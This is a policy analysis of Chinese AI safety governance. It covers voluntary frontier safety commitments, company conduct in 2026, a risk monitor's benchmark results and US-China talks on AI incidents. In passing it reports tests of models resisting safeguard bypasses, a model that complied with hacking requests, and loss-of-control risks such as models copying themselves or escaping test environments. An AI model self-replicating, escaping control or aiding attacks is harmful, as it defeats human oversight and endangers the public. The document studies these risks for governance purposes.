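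The reply is even weaker for open-weight models, because neither the developer nor the Party-state can recall the weights once thousands of people have copies. The state can block a release, and TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that one leading developer has begun to set its own conditions. But officials would have to test the model without its filters before publication, and no binding rule yet requires them to do so for the risks TC260 describes.

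## Safety commitments by Chinese AI companies

Because no binding Chinese rule requires tests for deception or resistance to shutdown, much depends on developers' voluntary commitments. A frontier safety commitment is a developer's public promise to test its models for severe risks and to act when a model crosses a set threshold. A complete commitment specifies the risks, the tests, the thresholds, and the company's response, and it allows outsiders to check.

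Suppose the Beijing laboratory from the earlier example promises to test every new model for help with making dangerous pathogens. It asks two groups of biology students to plan the same procedure, one with the model and one with only a search engine. If the first group produces twice as many workable plans, the laboratory keeps the weights private until new safeguards bring the figure down. A university biosafety group repeats the test and publishes the result. Because the laboratory sets the threshold before the test, its managers can't look at the results first and then decide that they are acceptable. The university's publication also lets people outside the laboratory learn if the model failed.

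Western policies are often incomplete too. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, an American organization that tests AI models, found that three leading policies set conditions for halting development and deployment. The companies expressed only an intention to explore outside oversight.

### Seoul and the seventeen companies

Zhipu AI signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) lists two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, among the twenty signatories. The companies promised to assess risks throughout a model's life, set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain how they would respond. In the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy the model. They also agreed to publish their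 safety frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025.

Zhang and colleagues, drawing partly on a December 2025 METR review, found that none of the three Chinese signatories had published the safety framework they had promised. Eight of the twenty signatories had failed to publish one, including five of the seventeen from other countries. The Chinese record is worse, but three companies are a small sample.

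The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, grades leading AI developers. Its *AI Safety Index* (2025) credits Zhipu and Elon Musk's xAI with sharing more than before about how they assess risks. But Zhipu has not published thresholds, so outsiders cannot know what test result would make it stop.

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance, signed a separate set of AI Safety Commitments. They promised to assess models before release, keep testing them afterwards and deal promptly with vulnerabilities. The tests were to include red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its failures, and alignment checks, which assess whether the model behaves as its developers intend. The commitments cover much of routine safety work, but the signatories set no thresholds and did not promise to hold back a dangerous model.

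An updated version followed in July 2025, with five new signatories. It added a promise to strengthen assessment of misuse in "frontier fields", which Zhang and colleagues read as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse. But the phrase is vague enough that a company could keep the promise by studying a new kind of fraud.

### Who convenes the promises

The December 2024 text came from the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a state-backed body whose secretariat is at the think tank CAICT. The alliance can act quickly when regulators are worried. In early 2026, an open-source agent called OpenClaw spread through Chinese technology companies and local governments. The national cybersecurity emergency centre warned that the agent might misread an instruction and delete emails or production data, and regulators restricted its use in state-owned companies and agencies. In March the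 alliance told organizations to monitor agents in real time and shut them down if they behaved abnormally.

The China AI Safety and Development Association convened the session at which companies signed the 2025 version. It is a network of Chinese research institutions that also serves as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes.

The most detailed Chinese text is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a July 2025 document by Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety. It is a template for any developer of general-purpose models and sets two kinds of threshold, called yellow lines and red lines. A model that approaches a yellow line needs stronger protection and more oversight before work proceeds. Crossing a red line can lead to limits on further development or public release.

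One red line for biology is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". The two organizations recommend judging how close a model is to this line with tests such as WMDP-Bio, which asks about hazardous biological knowledge, and LAB-Bench, which covers practical laboratory research. A high score is a warning, but it does not show that a novice could make a pathogen with the model's help. Studies like the one with the biology students would come closer to measuring that, but they cost far more.

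The laboratory also tested recent models against the lines in 2025. None crossed a red line, and all fell in either the green zone, for routine use, or the yellow zone, for stricter control. Models have become much more capable since then.

| | Seoul, May 2024 | Industry alliance, December 2024 | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | Severe risks, which each company identifies | Vulnerabilities and other risks in general | Cyber offence, biological threats, loss of control and others |
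| Tests | Before release and, as appropriate, before and during training | Before release and throughout the model's life | Forecasts before development, tests before release, monitoring afterwards |
| Thresholds | Each company sets its own | None | Yellow and red lines |
| Action | A process set in advance; no development or deployment in the extreme case | Timely fixes | More protection at yellow; possible limits on development or release at red |
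| Outside checking | The company explains what part outsiders play, if any | No independent test required | Depends on the company that adopts it |
| Who has promised | Twenty companies, three of them Chinese | Seventeen Chinese companies | Nobody, unless a company adopts it |

The more demanding Chinese texts bind fewer companies. How China produced these texts fits the doctrine of coordinated governance better than their content does. Anthropic wrote the first frontier safety policy, to govern its own work, in September 2023, and governments later built on the idea. In China, state-linked bodies brought companies together to sign a common text. The doctrine leads us to expect that arrangement, but it doesn't explain why thresholds were left out.

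### What companies did in 2026

Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in stages. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company delayed releasing the weights because of the cybersecurity risk. A delay gives software makers time to fix flaws before attackers get a copy they can modify. According to Axios, Zhipu says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 software flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity.

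The delay is the kind of action that the Seoul signatories promised, and it probably hurt Zhipu, since developers choose its models partly for their open weights. But a single delay doesn't commit Zhipu to handling later models the same way. Unless Zhipu says which test result led to the delay and what would end it, outsiders can't tell what it would do with the next model.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, with the weights due by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test by the British and American government institutes, so K3 had an outside check, though from foreign governments. By late October, Moonshot had added restrictions on cyber offence, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. If those restrictions are filters on Moonshot's own servers, they do not affect copies of K3 that people have already downloaded.

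In August, ByteDance reportedly created a top-level department for AI data and safety, equal in rank to its research unit Seed and its video business Douyin, according to TechNode's *ByteDance Reportedly Forms New AI Data and Safety Department* (2026). In October, Seed announced its own department, Model-Alignment & Preparedness. Its head, Yan Lin, reports to Seed's head, Wu Yonghui, and staff moved there from the Responsible AI team and the chatbot team, according to Caijing's *字节跳动 Seed 单独设立大模型安全与对齐部门* (2026).

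The new department's responsibilities resemble a frontier safety policy more closely than the 2024 pledge does. They cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, rules for how models should behave, safety assessments, training, safeguards and monitoring. Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) reports that Seed will be the first frontier laboratory in China with such a department. Seed is recruiting ten researchers and has promised them computing power comparable to what its frontier-model teams have, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026). Seed also plans to seek independent testing, but it has not announced whether the department can stop a release.

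DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyber offence, but it did not publish the results. Not publishing safety results seems to be common among Chinese developers. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, and could match published safety results to only 31 of them (3.6%), according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine models had results published at or before launch.

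Those figures measure publication, and companies may test more than they disclose. The count also goes back to 2021, when few developers anywhere published tests for severe risks. Still, Concordia AI found a similar pattern in a survey that counted developers instead of releases. Three of thirteen Chinese developers had published risk evaluations, according to Zhang and colleagues.

### What Concordia's monitor measures

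Concordia AI also runs its own tests through its Frontier AI Risk Monitor, which began by tracking models from fifteen leading developers in China and abroad. The monitor covers cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. In each area, it uses separate benchmarks to score what a model can do and how safely it behaves, and it reports a risk index. A model that becomes more capable without becoming safer is therefore a growing concern.

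In the year before the first report, for the third quarter of 2025, the highest risk index on record rose by 31% for cyber offence, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* gives the main results behind these figures:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber | Knowledge useful for cyberattacks | Top score rose from 68.9 to 88.0 in a year |
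| CyberSecEval 2 | Exploiting software flaws | Top score rose from 55.4 to 91.7 |
| CyBench | Hacking exercises | Top score rose from 25 to 40 |
| SOSBench-Bio | Refusing harmful biology requests | 15% of models refused more than 80%; 35% refused fewer than 20% |
| StrongReject | Resisting 31 methods of getting around safeguards | 40% of models scored above 80; 20% scored below 60 |
| MASK | Honesty | Four models scored above 80; 30% scored below 50 |

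Only OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models consistently scored above 80 on resisting attempts to bypass their safeguards. But the results did not differ consistently by country. The risk indices for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax in cyber, biology and chemistry rose and then fell. The index for Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply in biology, and the index for xAI's Grok rose steeply in loss of control.

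American government tests also found a large gap in safeguards. According to Just Security's *Test Standardize Restrict Chinese AI*, a DeepSeek model complied every time the Commerce Department's testing centre asked it for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all the requests. The article argues for restricting Chinese AI, and the centre belongs to a government that competes with China. Concordia's results are stronger evidence of the gap because a Beijing organization has little reason to flatter American companies.

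The monitor's report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety stagnated. Concordia launched a second version of the platform on 19 July 2026 and reported in August that risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. Some of the increase may come from changes to the platform, so the new indices may not be directly comparable with those from 2025.

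Concordia published its annual survey, *State of AI Safety in China (2026)*, in July. It also counted 57 Chinese research papers on frontier safety for April 2026, up from about 36 for June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Most of the research groups are at universities. China therefore has a growing number of people who could check companies' claims, but university groups can do little to check test results that companies haven't published.

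### Do promises matter when the state assigns the duties?

A simple argument for expecting little from these commitments is that Chinese companies answer primarily to regulators, who decide which harms count and punish managers for failures. Managers therefore assign staff to the harms that regulators punish. Officials punish prohibited content and missing labels but do not yet require tests for severe risks, so a company can sign a pledge on severe risks and neglect it without penalty.

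*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo et al., 2026) reports that Chinese laboratories treat safety as a compliance obligation, and that regulators focus more on content than on catastrophic misuse. *How China Sees AI Safety* (China Media Project, 2025) adds that the Party's aim of using AI to build national strength seriously constrains what individual companies and scientists can do. A laboratory that wanted to pause for safety would have to consider whether officials would see the pause as a setback for the country.

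The low rate of publication fits this account, but it could also be because Chinese companies are used to submitting security assessments to the state in private and might handle tests for dangerous capabilities the same way. The existing filing does not require such tests, so regulators may not be receiving the results either.

The opposing argument is that a pledge organized by the state is a first draft of a binding rule. Officials can use it to learn what companies can do, and companies get time to prepare before penalties apply. This happened with recommendation algorithms, for which an industry committee wrote a pledge and technical requirements before the CAC's 2022 rules took effect. On this view, the 2024 commitments should not be judged by their lack of penalties, because penalties come later.

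So far, however, TC260 has weakened its guidance on severe risks. When it turned its 2024 requirements into a national standard in 2025, it dropped the passage on weapons, malware and AI that copies itself. Including the passage in the standard might have given it more force.

California offers a clearer example of a promise becoming law. Two years after Anthropic published its policy, the state passed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman et al., 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance around the world. New York has passed a similar law that takes effect in January 2027. In the European Union, developers can follow a voluntary code with similar requirements to show that they are meeting their legal duties. China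 has no rule comparable to SB 53, two years after the seventeen Chinese companies signed their pledge.

Western companies have a better but still unreliable record on written policies. At least twelve companies had frontier safety frameworks by late 2025, more than double the number a year earlier, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The frameworks varied in quality. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute thought that Meta set its trigger for safeguards too high and that xAI did not explain how crossing a threshold would lead to safeguards. They also found that outside reviews across the industry were far from independent.

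Voluntary promises can also weaken. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. It cited collective action problems, because a company that pauses alone may fall behind those that continue. Companies in Beijing and Hangzhou face the same pressure. This suggests that the lack of enforcement matters in both the United States and China, whatever their governments' doctrines.

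The first argument has trouble explaining what companies did in 2026. No rule required Zhipu to delay releasing its weights or ByteDance to set up a department for biological and nuclear risks. Commercial motives may account for some of this. Seed's recruitment notice described safety as a capability that will determine whether companies can deploy models at scale, and Thorbecke (2026) argues in *The AI arms race has a new front* that China's AI industry is finding safety harder to disregard.

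Companies may also have been anticipating state action. In July, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, with options as severe as barring public release, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026). Cheung and Wang (2026) wrote in August, in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, that officials were converging on a three-tier system in which companies could release basic models freely, frontier models would face a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China. A company that expected such a review would have good reason to delay releasing risky weights and to hire people who could answer officials' questions.

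Companies seem to follow the state's priorities before any penalty exists. Zhipu and Moonshot both acted on cyber offence, which worries Chinese security officials a great deal. In Concordia AI's tests, safeguards against misuse were improving, but safety on loss of control was not. According to Concordia AI, a major state-affiliated think tank had ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low governance priority in late 2025 because it seemed unlikely in the near term. Cyberattacks also do immediate damage to customers, though, so companies might have addressed them first without any signal from Beijing.

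If this reading is right, a pledge matters mainly as a sign of what officials may require next. TC260's stronger warnings in September 2026 could then lead companies to do more about loss of control, even though its framework is not binding. Outside assessments are one place where such a change might show. CAICT has invited companies to register for its 2026 safety assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). If a developer submitted its strongest model and published a bad result, neither enforcement nor public relations would easily explain the decision.

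### Tying company policies to emergency planning

Zhang and colleagues propose a way to give these promises legal force without waiting for a national AI law. They start from an aim the leadership already has. In April 2025 Xi called for systems of technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response for AI. China's Emergency Response Law divides such work into four phases, and company safety policies would mainly serve the first two:

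| Phase | What the proposal adds for AI |
|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Company policies with thresholds and matching safeguards; channels for sharing information about threats |
| Monitoring and early warning | Regular tests for dangerous capabilities; watching for suspicious requests and for AI copying itself across computing clusters |
| Response and rescue | Restricting access to a dangerous model, fixing it and reporting the incident |
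| Recovery and reconstruction | Investigations that do not assign blame, revised policies and practice exercises |

The CAC would enforce these commitments through its filing system. In addition to the documents and content tests already required, a company would submit a frontier safety policy that sets several thresholds above its model's current abilities and states which safeguards it would add at each one. The model would also have to pass tests for catastrophic risks, perhaps Shanghai AI Laboratory's existing set. Regulators could let companies choose their own thresholds, as California does, or set the thresholds and safeguards themselves.

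This would make the missing parts of the December 2024 pledge conditions for launching a product, under a regulator that companies already take seriously. It also fits the doctrine closely, since the company would write the plan and the state would check it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on good tests and sensible thresholds, and that both could miss unforeseen dangers. They also warn that government-led systems can become rigid and that companies that audit themselves may underreport.

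Blame-free investigations would be a bigger change for China than the paperwork. They work because engineers can admit mistakes safely, but the CAC routinely has companies punish the staff responsible for a violation. An engineer who had seen colleagues penalized over a missing label would hesitate to report that a model had escaped its test environment.

Because the proposal relies on the filing system, the Beijing laboratory would still not have to give the CAC a safety policy for a model it used only in-house. Covering that model would require a duty that begins during development, which the national AI law could create. Zhang and colleagues suggest the law as a second route and point to the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' model law, which would require developers to assess risks before and during deployment. That wording would have to be broader to cover a model that its developer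 never deploys outside the company.

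## What the doctrine means for international coordination

A law that covered in-house models would still apply only to laboratories in China. Chinese officials have separate proposals for the rest of the world. These borrow some of the language of coordinated governance, but they give no single authority the role that the Party-state has at home. Instead, governments lead together and are equals in principle.

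### What China proposes abroad

Xi launched the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at a Beijing forum for countries in the Belt and Road programme, through which China finances and builds infrastructure abroad. The government published a more detailed Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai in July 2025. Neither document is binding.

| Subject | 2023 Initiative | 2025 Action Plan |
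|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Governments above all, with equal rights whatever their size, strength or social system | Governments, with companies, researchers and international bodies taking part |
| Sovereignty | Suppliers of AI must obey the laws of the countries they sell to, and nobody may use AI to interfere in another state's affairs | Respect for sovereignty is one of the guiding principles |
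| United Nations | Supports discussing an international AI body within the UN framework | Treats the UN as the main channel and supports its scientific panel and global dialogue on AI |
| Development | Every country may develop and use AI; opposes exclusive groups and technological barriers | Computing infrastructure, shared data and training for developing countries |
| Severe risks | Human control, with testing and grading by level of risk | Risk assessment, testing, and sharing information about threats and emergencies |

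The principle of sovereignty protects China's rules at home. Under it, a foreign company that offers a chatbot in China must accept Chinese limits on political content, and other governments have no standing to object. Tests for severe risks are compatible with this principle if each government runs them in its own country. Foreign inspections of a Beijing laboratory would be harder to reconcile with it, although a sovereign state can consent to inspections by treaty.

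Treating development as a right wins China support from poorer countries and gives it a principled objection to American chip controls. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution, with more than 140 co-sponsors, on helping developing countries build their AI capacity. China's language has hardly changed since 2023. When the United States signed an AI supply-chain agreement with nine countries in November 2026, China's foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called AI the common wealth of humanity and objected to drawing ideological lines and forming closed circles, according to China News Service's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026).

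Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization at the same Shanghai conference in July 2025, with Shanghai as the likely headquarters. Chinese officials gave it three aims: cooperation on innovation, wider access to AI, and *xietong gongzhi*, which combines the doctrine's two Chinese terms. It was meant to help countries align their development plans, rules and technical standards while respecting their differences. The aims did not include inspecting laboratories or penalizing members.

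China's legislature ratified the founding agreement in November 2026. The agreement binds only the states that join, so its value for frontier AI depends on whether countries with leading developers do. The United States has the most such developers, and Trump opposes global AI rules. The organization is also in tension with China's support for the UN as the main channel for international coordination. Chinese officials present the two as complementary, but a body based in Shanghai gives China more influence over the agenda than it has at the UN in New York or Geneva.

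### "Coordinated governance" without a leader

In November 2026 the World Internet Conference published a study that uses the English phrase "coordinated governance" in an international sense. The conference, a Beijing-based organization, grew out of an annual event the CAC helped run. Its secretary-general, Ren Xianliang, is a former deputy head of the CAC.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) defines the term as cooperation among countries and other actors on evaluation, verification, incident response and capacity building, in which each actor has clear responsibilities and shares evidence about risks. Those responsibilities should depend on who actually controls a model, its permissions and its uses, and on who has the information and ability to respond. Within China, by contrast, the Party-state assigns the roles. The international definition names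 no leader, and Xi also named none when he described international internet governance in 2018.

The three leaders of the study work at Renmin University, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and the University of Cambridge. Its contributors include people from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and CAICT, as well as the British Standards Institution and SaferAI, a French non-profit. The study does not represent any country's official position, but its list of contributors shows that Chinese companies and state-linked institutes can put their names to fairly demanding language on verification.

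The assessment measured how ready 24 countries were for frontier AI risks, using 22 indicators in six dimensions and public information up to 31 August 2026. Most countries did relatively well on institutions and organization but worse on technical testing, verification, compliance and accountability. Fewer than 30% of the countries, or at most seven per indicator, had fairly stable arrangements for controlling how companies deploy AI, for governing data, supply chains and open-source models, or for reporting incidents and near misses.

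Qiao and colleagues stress that the assessment is not a ranking. Because it relies on public documents, it would underrate a government that runs strict tests in secret and overrate one that had published an emergency plan but never practised it.

The study ranks crime and other misuse, false information, and failures of critical systems above catastrophic risks as present concerns because these three have already caused considerable harm. For dangers that may be widespread and hard to reverse, it still recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, setting thresholds in advance, and ensuring that people can take over or shut down a system. It also recommends that countries coordinate verification so that outsiders can compare safety commitments and track whether developers keep them. It does not cover military AI, where governments would probably find verification hardest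 to accept.

### The talks with the United States

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Xi and President Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but they set out no way to verify compliance.

Trump and Xi revived the talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026, agreeing on a dialogue between the two governments. Diplomacy and science had shaped the first round in Geneva, but trade negotiators were now the main coordinators, according to an analysis from Fudan University's centre on AI governance. The trade teams met often and had a stable channel. The centre also expected the arrangement to pull the dialogue towards trade issues such as export controls.

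China and the United States held their first AI dialogue during the eighth round of their trade negotiations, in the United States. China's commerce ministry confirmed the dialogue on 24 September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

#### The September summit

Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. Before he and Trump met, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi then urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, as The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports, so Trump's description of the Chinese position was wrong or at least incomplete.

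Both governments published lists of results. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which match closely except that they use different names for the technology.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence", or SI | AI |
| Dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree to establish it |
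| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House also said that the two sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The term does not appear in the official Chinese list, published in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Trump prefers "SI" as a name for AI, so the difference probably matters little in practice. It would matter if an official later argued that an incident with an ordinary model did not count as a "super intelligence" incident.

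Neither text defines "incident". Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which events would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report.

玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a social media account run by China's state broadcaster, gave the fullest Chinese account of what should come next. A person involved in the negotiations told it that time had been very short in September and that the two sides planned to take up specific issues in November. The account saw three realistic directions:

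- The two sides could agree how to classify and grade AI risks, including which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control.
- They could settle which incidents to report, how quickly and in what detail, and what would follow if one side failed to report.
- They could place AI governance in a broader framework, with full Chinese participation and a voice for more countries.

The second item goes well beyond what either government has announced, because it includes consequences when a country stays silent. The account's views are a guide to official thinking but do not bind the government.

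#### The Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the Shenzhen meeting to advance the dialogue. He also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that a week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

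Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that they both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what that meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The headline calls this an agreement, which is more than the interview supports.

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called on the two countries to communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry's version also has Trump calling for cooperation on super intelligence, but describes no safety mechanism. The Chinese account does not mention guardrails. That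 same day, Trump spoke against global regulation that could control or stifle AI.

"Minimum guardrails" is therefore Trump's description of a shared attitude. The firm results are still the dialogue and the incident channel from September. The leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

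### A slowdown, a declaration and export controls

In September 2026, American AI companies proposed slowing frontier development. Around the same time, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on AI's promise and grave risks that described a race between democratic and authoritarian governments. *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026) reports that on 14 September the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

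Guo attacks the framing of the debate but leaves open whether Beijing would accept some other limit on frontier AI. The design of a limit would matter greatly to China. Suppose a Chinese laboratory is six months behind an American one. If both halve their speed, the Chinese laboratory needs a year to reach the American one's present level. If both stop at a common ceiling just above that level, the Chinese laboratory catches up. Chinese officials therefore have reason to oppose an equal slowdown, especially one combined with chip controls, while American officials have reason to oppose a ceiling.

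Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. According to The Next Web, the signatories committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits. Neither China nor the United States signed.

A more likely reason for China's absence than its doctrine is that it would have gained little by joining a small group it had not organized while it was negotiating directly with Washington. The United States stayed out too, and China does sign some texts drafted outside the UN. It signed the Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI risks in Britain in 2023 and the declaration at the Paris AI summit of February 2025, which the United States and Britain declined to sign.

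China introduced its own controls on AI exports in October 2026, though Concordia AI did not expect them to end open-weight releases. In 2020 the commerce and science ministries had already added personalized recommendation technology to a list of restricted exports, which gave Beijing a say over any sale of TikTok.

Chinese export controls are hard to reconcile with the 2023 Initiative's opposition to technological barriers. Chinese officials could reply that they are responding to American controls and protecting national security, the reason American officials give for theirs. The controls could also make verification harder. Foreign testers can now download and examine many Chinese models, but they could not do this with the most capable ones if the state kept those in the country, as some analysts expected in August.

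### Does a state-centred system make agreement easier?

There is a plausible argument that China would be an unusually good partner for an agreement on severe AI risks. It rests on four premises:

1. The Party-state can make Chinese developers keep a promise.
2. It speaks with one voice, so a negotiator's word commits the whole government.
3. Its leaders fear the same catastrophes as other governments.
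4. It can let others check.

An American president, by comparison, faces Congress, the courts, state governments and companies that can sue. If all four premises were true, one decision in Beijing could accomplish what might take years in Washington. But some of the premises are much better supported than others.

#### Can the state bind its developers?

The evidence for this premise is strong when officials know what a company is doing, because they can keep its chatbot offline, restrict what it sends abroad and almost certainly halt a training run.

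The premise fails for weights that people have already downloaded, and it is weaker for in-house models. The Chinese government can sincerely promise that no Chinese laboratory will build a certain kind of model without knowing that one already is.

The state's power over companies can also make its promises less credible. A leadership that can impose a limit without a court or an opposition party blocking it can drop the limit just as easily. Other countries would learn of the change only if Beijing announced it or someone detected the results. American promises are fragile for other reasons. A president can abandon a predecessor's executive agreement, and a treaty needs approval from two-thirds of the Senate.

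#### Does China speak with one voice?

The agencies behind China's public statements agree less than the highly consistent wording suggests. The phrase "always under human control" appears in nearly the same form in the 2023 Initiative, Xi's July speech and the Shenzhen account.

In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society describes a contest between "security hawks" and "development boosters". Washington had approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to Chinese AI companies, which wanted the computing power. Beijing slowed the purchases while officials argued over whether the chips would deepen dependence on the United States. An American negotiator who thought China simply wanted more chips would have misjudged how much an offer of H200s would appeal to Beijing.

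It is also hard for outsiders to tell who is responsible for the AI dialogue. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked when it would meet and whether senior officials would attend. Mao Ning of the foreign ministry told the reporter to ask the "competent department", according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？外交部回应* (2026). The commerce ministry runs the trade talks, but the CAC, the industry ministry and the state security ministry would have to carry out a promise made by its team.

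The top leadership can settle such disputes, which is an advantage if Xi cares enough about an agreement to intervene. Below that level, China's government divides its work much as other governments do. The American side has not been consistent either. Within ten days, Bessent described plans to share testing methods and Trump denounced strong regulation of the same technology.

#### Does it fear the same risks?

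Fears overlap most on cyberattacks. Lee reports that Chinese officials first treated Anthropic's Mythos, a model with advanced hacking skills, as American hype or an excuse to restrict Chinese access. They later worried that American companies might develop such tools, deny them to China, and leave Chinese telecoms and infrastructure exposed. That worry gives Beijing a reason to want rules on misuse, the escalation of cyberattacks, and crisis communication.

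However, the two governments may fear the same technology for opposite reasons, China because it cannot obtain an American model and the United States because anyone can download a Chinese one. Paul Triolo, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, suggests that Washington consider including China in the defensive use of powerful models, so that both countries can protect critical infrastructure. That would address the Chinese fear directly, but it would also give a rival better knowledge of American tools.

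Preventing loss of control is a more clearly shared interest, because an escaped model could harm the country that built it as well as others. Yuyuan Tantian focuses its proposals for incident reporting on runaway and escaped models, in line with the warnings in TC260's latest framework, but it also mentions deepfakes that undermine social trust. Chinese officials could treat a viral political fake as an AI incident, while American officials would probably see an alert about one as a request for help with censorship. The two sides could avoid this problem by listing a few kinds of event to report, such as a model copying itself to outside servers, without trying to agree on everything *anquan* covers.

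Both governments might believe that uncontrolled AI would be a disaster and still fail to coordinate, because each might conclude that falling behind the other is more likely to hurt it.

#### Can it let others check?

The weakest premise of international coordination is that outsiders can verify China's compliance. The Chinese state keeps companies' security assessments and its own test questions private, so outsiders have little to examine even when nobody is trying to hide a violation.

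Chinese law adds to the difficulty. Under Article 36 of the Data Security Law, a company may not give data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement body without official approval. In 2023 the legislature widened the Counter-Espionage Law to cover documents and data related to national security and interests, even if they are not state secrets. That spring, Chinese authorities raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for clients, and detained five of its staff. If a foreign inspector asked an engineer about a failed safety test, the engineer would have to wonder whether it was legal to answer.

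China's doctrine makes verification harder but does not rule it out, since secretive one-party states have accepted inspectors before. The Soviet Union allowed American teams to visit its missile sites under a 1987 treaty. China has received hundreds of inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, including some at ordinary chemical plants. Both treaties set out what inspectors could see and imposed the same duties on every party.

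Chinese developers have also made some checking easy, without meaning to, by releasing models for download. The British and American testing institutes examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 without visiting its laboratory, while Chinese officials have no equivalent way to examine a closed American model such as Mythos. China's released models are therefore more open to outside checks than American ones, although outsiders still can't examine any more capable models that a laboratory hasn't released.

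#### Which obstacles come from the doctrine?

One way to tell whether an obstacle to coordination comes from China's doctrine or from its competition with the United States is to ask whether the obstacle would remain if the doctrine were different but the competition continued.

| Obstacle | Main source | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No independent Chinese body can contradict the state's account | Doctrine | The Party-state assigns roles to associations, experts and laboratories and can change them |
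| Companies and officials keep safety tests private | Doctrine and commercial secrecy | The state treats the results as information for regulators; companies elsewhere also withhold some |
| Objections to foreign inspectors | Sovereignty and rivalry | Sovereignty is central to China's proposals, but American officials would also resist Chinese inspectors |
| Fear of espionage | Rivalry, made worse by Chinese security law | Each side suspects that inspectors would steal technology |
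| Disputes over advanced chips | Rivalry and US policy | The United States restricts sales, while Beijing limits its own dependence |
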